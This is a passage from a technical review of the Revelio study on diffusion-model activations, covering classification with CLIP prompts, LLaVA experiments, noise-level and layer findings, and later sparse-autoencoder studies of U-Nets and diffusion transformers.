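On pets at t = 25, these prompts raise accuracy from 88.61 to 90.68 at up_ft1 and from 69.97 to 85.25 at the bottleneck. The second gain is so large that it is probably poor evidence of how much breed information the bottleneck encodes on its own. The prompt passes CLIP's guess into the activations, where Diff-C can learn to read it. One version of CLIP alone scores 85.4 on pets, almost the same as the bottleneck with these prompts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that such prompts give a model an unfair advantage.

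The prompts also help on Caltech-101. Kim and colleagues write that the prompts generally help on all three datasets. For aircraft, however, they lower accuracy at up_ft1 at three of the four noise levels, by 1.38 points at t = 25. Kim and colleagues suggest that captions in the model's training data rarely name specific aircraft. Wrong guesses may also matter, since the same version of CLIP identifies only 19.3 per cent of the aircraft correctly.

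The generic prompt "a photo of a pet" lowers the classifier's score by 3.14 points at t = 25 and 3.13 at t = 200, even though it correctly describes every photograph in the collection.

### Answering questions about pictures

In another test, Kim and colleagues added diffusion activations to LLaVA, which answers questions about images by feeding the output of a vision network into a language model. LLaVA normally uses CLIP as its vision network. They combined CLIP with either up_ft1 activations or DINOv2, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images. The scores compare LLaVA's answers with reference answers by GPT-4.

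| Vision input | Overall | Complex reasoning | Conversation | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 56.6 | 68.4 | 43.9 | 50.4 |
| CLIP + DINOv2 | 47.0 | 59.9 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| CLIP + up_ft1, t = 25 | **59.9** | 67.9 | **51.3** | **56.2** |
| CLIP + up_ft1, t = 200 | 56.8 | **70.5** | 45.6 | 45.7 |

The activations at t = 25 improve conversation and description, but not complex reasoning. At t = 200, the overall gain almost disappears. Kim and colleagues also report a gain of 1.1 points on a second benchmark, MM-Vet.

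The grading is noisy. Each overall score is LLaVA's mark divided by the mark for GPT-4's reference answers. Those answers presumably stayed the same across the four tests, but their mark varied between 82.7 and 84.8 overall, and between 87.1 and 94.1 for conversation alone. LLaVA's own mark rose by 3 points with the t = 25 activations, which is not far above this variation. The diffusion activations also passed through two extra trainable layers, while the DINOv2 output did not. Kim and colleagues tested only up_ft1, so the experiment cannot show that it is the best layer for this purpose.

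### Comparisons with earlier classifiers

Kim and colleagues compare Diff-C with the Diffusion Classifier, which judges candidate prompts by how well the model estimates noise with each one. Diff-C scores 88.69 on pets, against 87.3 for the Diffusion Classifier, and 65.07 on aircraft, against 26.04. But Diff-C trains on labelled examples, while the Diffusion Classifier needs only the class names. The large gap on aircraft therefore reflects the labelled examples as well as the quality of the activations.

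Diff-C is about 185 times as fast, taking about 0.13 seconds per image against 24 seconds. Kim and colleagues call the difference four orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 10,000. They note, however, that Diff-C requires training a classifier first.

A fairer comparison is with a 520-million-weight classifier that the Diffusion Classifier's developers trained on bottleneck activations from Stable Diffusion 2.0. It scores 75.9 on pets and 35.2 on aircraft. Kim and colleagues claim improvements of 15.07 and 29.87 points over it, which they credit to their informed choice of layer. Only the pet figure uses prompts from CLIP. With an empty prompt, the pet improvement is 12.79 points, which is still large.

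However, the two systems use different diffusion models and classifier designs as well as different layers. The classifier alone may matter a great deal, since Diff-C gets only 56.80 from the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which is closely related to version 2.0. Kim and colleagues' own comparison of layers is better evidence for choosing up_ft1 because it uses one model and one classifier design.

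### Later studies of noise levels

Later studies with other classifiers mostly support the finding that low noise works best and that its exact level matters little. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Representation Dynamics of Diffusion Models via Low-Dimensional Modeling*, also offer a theory of why accuracy often peaks at some noise rather than none. In their simplified model, an image combines a class-specific part with smaller details, of relative size δ, that have nothing to do with its class. The ideal denoiser multiplies the two parts by different factors, where σ is the amount of noise relative to the image:

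$$\text{class part: } \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{details: } \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2+\sigma^2}$$

With δ = 0.2 and σ = 0.2, the class part keeps 96 per cent of its strength and the details keep only half, so the class stands out more. At higher noise, the denoiser can no longer identify the image's class, and accuracy falls. This fits the idea that moderate noise helps on Caltech-101 by hiding fine detail.

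Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested a DiT on a subset of ImageNet. Accuracy stayed between 73.5% and 76.1% from almost no noise to σ = 0.339 (about t = 100 under the DiT's noise schedule), then fell to 66.5% at σ = 0.719 (about t = 200). This matches the drop that Kim and colleagues saw in their own DiT at t = 200. The theory covers only noise levels, and its developers leave differences between layers to future work.

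### Later studies of layers

In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan (2026) ran the kind of test missing from Revelio, though on a different model. They trained a U-Net on plankton images, averaged its activations over the grid as Kim and colleagues had done for the autoencoders, and trained a linear classifier on the averages. A linear classifier only weights and adds its inputs, so it can transform them much less than Diff-C can.

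Accuracy on 70 plankton classes peaked at 92.4 per cent at t = 25, in the last block of the first enlarging stage. It fell to between 81.7 and 85.7 per cent in the first two blocks of the third stage. Between t = 1 and t = 100, accuracy at the best block changed by less than one percentage point. Averaged activations therefore also show a peak partway through the enlarging half, followed by a decline. The peak's exact position differs from that in Revelio, where it was at up_ft1, the second enlarging block. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues did not test the bottleneck, and their best block was the only one in the enlarging half with an attention layer.

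Other papers give stronger evidence than *Revelio* that classifiers work best on activations from the middle of a DiT. In *Diff-Feat*, Lan, Zheng and Yin (2025) trained linear classifiers on the activations of a 28-block DiT to recognise 500 categories of things in photographs. Block 12 was best at every noise level they tried. This is compatible with *Revelio*'s result, since *Revelio* tested blocks 10 and 14 but none between them. *Diff-Feat* used a 256-pixel model, and at that size label spread had barely distinguished the blocks. *LayerSync* (2025) reports that classification accuracy also rises in SiT, a relative of the DiT, and peaks before the final blocks, which turn the activations back into a compressed image.

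The reason for the peak is less certain. Kim and colleagues describe visual information going from coarse to fine and back to coarse with depth. In October 2026, Meng, Huang and colleagues argued in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong* that the common coarse-to-fine explanation has little support in transformers, where every block has the same resolution. They trained DiT-style models with different prediction targets, such as the noise, the clean image or the difference between them, then tested how well each block's activations matched corresponding points on different objects.

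Matching performance rose and then fell with depth, and the shape of this curve hardly changed with the noise level. Meng and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the later blocks adding the required prediction to the activations, which obscures information about the objects without erasing it. As evidence, they show that a linear formula can recover the compressed image more accurately with depth, while the more abstract content peaks at about the same block as matching performance. The length of the curve's initial flat stretch also depended on the prediction target, so the best block in one DiT may not be the best in another.

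Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that up_ft2 is closer to the model's task of rebuilding the image. This account could also explain why Diff-C can still identify most breeds from up_ft2 while the autoencoder's most active features there have little to do with breed. However, Meng and colleagues chose transformers to avoid the U-Net's changes in resolution, so whether the same thing happens in Stable Diffusion 1.5 is untested.

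## Other sparse autoencoders for diffusion models, 2024 to 2026

Kim and colleagues measured what a model's activations contain when it processes a photograph. They made no interventions, meaning that they never changed an SAE feature while the model was generating an image. Their results are therefore correlations. A feature that activates for Persian cats shows that the layer holds information about the breed, but the model might draw Persian cats without using that feature's direction. To test for cause, researchers add a multiple of the direction f to the activation x during generation and check whether the picture changes as expected:

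$$x' = x + \alpha f$$

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative α weakens it. Several groups ran such tests between 2024 and 2026, first on U-Nets and then on transformers.

### SDXL Turbo, October 2024

A month before *Revelio* appeared, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL that can generate an image in one step. Of the 11 transformer blocks in its U-Net that use the prompt, they chose the four that most influence the image: one in the shrinking half, one at the bottleneck and two in the enlarging half. They trained on each block's update (its output minus its input) to isolate what the block contributes.

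They kept a separate vector for each of the 256 grid positions, so 1.5 million captions produced 384 million vectors per block. Each autoencoder had 5,120 units, or one for every 75,000 vectors. Unlike the autoencoders in *Revelio*, these were too small to give each image its own unit. Keeping the positions separate also shows where in the picture each feature is active.

To measure the features' effects, Surkov and colleagues generated pairs of images from the same noise, with prompts that differed in one respect, such as "pig" and "bunny". A segmentation model outlined the two animals. They then regenerated the bunny, adding the features most specific to the pig and subtracting those most specific to the bunny, which produced an animal with traits of both. Across 296 pairs and nine kinds of edit, they scored how well the result matched the new prompt and how far it departed from the original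 picture. SAE features gave a better trade-off than single neurons or whole activations for every kind of edit except deleting an object. Deletions commonly failed because the object moved elsewhere in the picture.

Surkov and colleagues describe the block in the shrinking half as responsible for composition, the first block in the enlarging half for detail, and the second for style. In the benchmark, edits to objects drew mostly on features from the detail block, and edits to colour, material, background or style drew mostly on the style block. These counts show where the activations of the two images differ, and each edit could combine features from all four blocks, so they don't measure the effect of one block alone. Few of the features selected in the benchmark came from the composition block, so the evidence for its role comes from interactive experiments, in which researchers painted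 features onto an image and looked at the result.

The different roles of the SDXL Turbo blocks broadly fit *Revelio*, where features for colour and background texture appeared in the last layer studied. Grid size can't explain the differences between the SDXL Turbo blocks, because all four have the same 16 by 16 grid, unlike the layers in *Revelio*. The results for the bottleneck are harder to reconcile. Kim and colleagues found their purest features for general object classes there, but Surkov and colleagues found that interventions there were less effective and that its role was unclear. Both results can be right, since a layer can contain information that has little influence on the picture.

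*Concept Steerers* (Kim and Ghadiyaram, January 2025), by two of *Revelio*'s authors, applied a k-SAE to the text encoder, the network that turns a prompt into numbers, and used it to remove nudity or change a picture's style. These interventions alter the encoded prompt and don't test the features that *Revelio* found in the image layers.

### Stable Diffusion during generation, April 2025

Tinaz and colleagues studied how features change as an image forms. They had Stable Diffusion 1.4 generate images from captions in 50 steps. They trained separate autoencoders on the updates of three blocks, the bottleneck and its nearest neighbour on either side, at the start, middle and end of generation. As in SDXL Turbo, each grid position supplied its own vector.

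To label the features automatically, they used detection and segmentation models to outline the objects in images generated from 40,000 captions, then gave a feature an object's name if the feature's map overlapped enough with the object's outline. To predict the layout of a new image, they looked up the names of the most active features at each position and compared them with the nouns in the prompt. They scored each prediction by dividing the overlap between the predicted and actual regions by the area of their union.

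At the first step, layout predictions from the bottleneck features scored about 0.26, although the network's estimate of the final image showed nothing recognisable yet. Two regions of equal size get this score when they share about 41 per cent of their area. The score is hard to judge alone, because a region that always covered the middle of the picture would also overlap many objects. By the halfway point, the layout was almost as easy to predict as at the end.

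Tinaz and colleagues then intervened at the bottleneck. They tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features there and subtracting them elsewhere. To change the style, they added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position.

| Stage of generation | Moving an object | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| High noise | Succeeds | Alters the layout instead |
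| Middle | Fails | Succeeds, and the layout stays |
| Low noise | Fails | Alters only fine texture |

In the middle stage, an attempt to put a book in the top left turned a teacup there into a book and left the original book where it was. The results for style are less certain than those for layout. Tinaz and colleagues picked the style features by looking at images that activated them halfway through generation, then matched them to features at the other stages with similar labels, so the middle-stage features were the best checked. The researchers also had to intervene strongly at high noise, probably because skip connections carry information around the bottleneck.

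### Reading a photograph and watching an image form

Tinaz and colleagues could predict object positions at the noisiest step, whereas Kim and colleagues found breeds and object classes easiest to recognise at low noise. These findings are compatible because the two groups gave the network different inputs. Kim and colleagues added noise to a finished photograph, so at high noise little of the photograph was left for the network to encode.

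Tinaz and colleagues started from pure noise, with no photograph in it. The network gradually turned this noise into a picture, and the noise and prompt together largely determined where the objects ended up. Activations at the first step could therefore predict the picture before it formed. The prompt also named the objects, whereas Kim and colleagues left the prompt empty.

In both studies, low-noise activations were the easiest to read. The layout predictions were most accurate near the end of generation, but by then interventions could no longer change the layout. The best noise level for reading content may therefore be a poor one for editing. Kim and colleagues hoped their findings would lead to better editing methods, but their best setting for breeds, t = 25, falls in the range where Tinaz and colleagues could change only fine texture.

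### Spatial information in diffusion transformers, 2025

Kim and colleagues also compared how a U-Net and a DiT represent space. They applied the coloured principal component maps of Tumanyan and colleagues to photographs of objects in unusual combinations. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the maps showed very coarse regions at the bottleneck, clear regions matching the objects at up_ft1, and lower-level detail at up_ft2. In the DiT, the colours blended in every block. They concluded that the DiT has no clear spatially localised information, and attributed this to each position in a transformer drawing on the whole image.

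The maps are weak evidence for this conclusion because they show only the three directions of greatest variation, out of 1,152. If those three encode something unrelated to objects, the maps will look blurred even if other directions locate objects precisely. Sparse autoencoders can find directions with less variation, and two studies in spring 2025 applied them to other transformers.

In March, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained an autoencoder for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image DiT. Like Kim and colleagues, they added noise to real images, but each grid position supplied its own vectors and one autoencoder covered all noise levels. Before encoding an activation, the autoencoder adjusts it with a scale and a shift that depend on the timestep:

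$$x_{mod} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}_t) + \text{shift}_t$$

On images from outside the training set, this adjustment lowered the average squared error from 0.0126 to 0.0102, still about four times the error on the training images. About 5 per cent of the units were active at once, compared with 0.04 per cent in *Revelio*, and having a larger share of units active makes accurate reconstruction easier.

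In the second-to-last layer, Huang and colleagues found features for an eagle's beak, for shadows, and for the near and far parts of a scene, each active in the matching region of the picture. They also changed features to remove a building's Rococo decoration and to make a boy look older. They show these edits only as examples and don't measure how often such edits work. Their reconstruction figures are averages over all 28 layers, so the figures don't show how the content differs between layers.

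In *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* (May 2025), Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues studied FLUX.1 Schnell, a 12-billion-parameter transformer that can generate an image in one step. They found that a few dozen directions account for most of the variation in its activations, and suggested that these directions might encode position or noise. If the DiT in *Revelio* has similar directions, they could explain the blended colours.

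These dominant directions also interfered with training. More than 99 per cent of the units in the first autoencoders were dead, even though some of these autoencoders explained over 60 per cent of the variation. When Shabalin and colleagues rescaled the activations so that every direction varied equally, the share of dead units fell below 30 per cent.

They then tested how easy the features are to describe. They gave a Gemini model images with a feature's active regions painted blue, and had it write a description and judge whether individual images fitted it. SAE features scored higher than single neurons. This is a stricter test than GPT-4o's ratings in *Revelio*, because a wrong description leads to wrong judgements. Typical features responded to concrete things such as hats and faces. Adding a feature to part of the grid often had the expected effect, but only if the prompt was already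 related to it. For example, adding an anime feature changed the picture for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person".

The two studies show that transformers can have features tied to particular regions of a picture. Neither used the DiT that Kim and colleagues examined, so the question remains open for that model.

### One autoencoder for the whole of generation, May 2026

Separate autoencoders for each noise level can't follow one feature as the noise level changes. Many features seem to persist, since Surkov and colleagues' autoencoders for one-step generation also reconstructed activations well throughout the 20 steps of the full Stable Diffusion XL. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) trained a single autoencoder, ReSAE, on the entire generation process.

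They recorded the update of the bottleneck's cross-attention layer in Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 steps, and joined the six activations at each grid position into one long vector. Activations at neighbouring steps are so similar that an ordinary autoencoder would spend most of its units on content that merely carries over. Yeung and colleagues therefore fitted a linear formula that predicts each activation a_i from the one before, and kept only the part it missed:

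$$r_i = a_i - (W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

ReSAE learns from the first activation and the five remainders. The linear formulas alone explained 67 per cent of the variation at the five later steps. ReSAE explained 31 per cent of the variation in the remainders, compared with 18 per cent for an equally sparse autoencoder trained on the unmodified activations. On the unmodified activations, ReSAE explained 47 per cent and the other autoencoder 58 per cent. Each did better on the data it was trained to rebuild, so these figures can't show which has the more useful features.

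In a more informative test, Yeung and colleagues switched the prompt at one of four steps during generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. They trained a classifier to identify the step from the resulting change in the features. It was right 45 per cent of the time with ReSAE and 31 per cent with the ordinary autoencoder; guessing would give 25 per cent. Separate autoencoders for each step, trained on the same remainders, reached 63 per cent, but each of their features exists at only one step.

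They repeated the test on a DiT by switching the class label at one of three steps. The five most informative ReSAE features identified the step 62 per cent of the time, against 54 per cent for those of an autoencoder modelled on TIDE. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the overall size of the change in the TIDE-style features alone identified the step 90 per cent of the time.

The strong linear link between steps may also help explain why Diff-C's accuracy in *Revelio* changed so little across low and moderate noise levels. If activations at neighbouring noise levels are mostly linear transformations of each other, a classifier trained separately at each level can undo much of the difference. This is only a possibility, because Yeung and colleagues used generated images and studied one layer per model, so they could not compare layers.

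### Accurate reconstruction with few usable features, September 2026

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 autoencoders to see how training choices affect the features. They used two DiTs that generate images in one step, five layers from each, three ways of limiting how many units are active, and five ways of preparing the activations. Every autoencoder had 18,432 units.

A k-sparse autoencoder on layer 2, an early layer, explained 99.97 per cent of the variation while using only 1.5 per cent of its units, or about 280. Dominant directions like those Shabalin and colleagues found in FLUX could explain this, since a few units are enough to rebuild activations that vary mainly in a few directions. Starting the autoencoder's offset at the average activation instead of zero increased the share of units in use in every comparison.

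Reconstruction quality was also a poor guide to differences between layers. Layer 26, the latest they tested, had lower explained variance than layer 2 in matched comparisons, but at least as large a share of features with enough example images to interpret. The layers in between showed no consistent trend.

Xu and colleagues count a feature as having enough examples if it is active in at least 64 different images. At most about 4.5 per cent of the units in the *Revelio* autoencoders could meet this rule on the pet photographs, because the photographs produced too few activations.

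To find a feature for an edit such as "red dress", Xu and colleagues use SigLIP 2, a network that places images and text in a shared space. For each feature, they average SigLIP 2's representations of the image patches that activate it most, then choose the feature whose average is closest to the representation of the text. Subtracting the representation of "dress" from that of "red dress" steers the search away from features for dresses in general and improved the edits in all 45 comparisons.

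Xu and colleagues tested 1,000 edits, each of which added a single feature's direction only at the positions the target object covered. The best autoencoders achieved 78 to 86 per cent of the improvement from a direction computed directly from a picture of the desired result. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the best strength for each edit after seeing the scores. In the two DiTs on which they trained the autoencoders, the rest of the picture changed less than half as much as when they rewrote the prompt. Changing activations at particular positions had a mostly local effect, which is further evidence that transformers can hold localised content.

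The studies of image activations differ in what they trained on and in how they tested cause:

| Study | Model | One training vector | Treatment of noise levels | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Mainly Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Average over a photograph | Separate autoencoders | None |
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | One position | One-step generation | 296 image pairs |
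| Huang and colleagues | PixArt-α | One position | One autoencoder, adjusted for timestep | Examples |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | One position | Separate autoencoders | Layout and style, at three stages |
| Shabalin and colleagues | FLUX.1 Schnell | One position | One-step generation | Examples |
| Yeung and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.5, DiT | One position at several steps | One autoencoder for all steps | 296 image pairs |
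| Xu and colleagues | Two one-step DiTs | One position | One-step generation | 1,000 edits |

Directions from other sources can change a picture in much the same way as SAE features, so such a change does not prove that an autoencoder has found the units the model itself uses. Three of the studies compared SAE features with plain differences between the activations of two images. Surkov and colleagues found the features better for most kinds of edit, though they also called the plain differences highly effective. Yeung and colleagues found neither method clearly better when both altered the picture equally. Xu and colleagues found that the plain difference matched the requested change better on average, but computing it requires a picture of the desired result, while their feature search needs only a text description.
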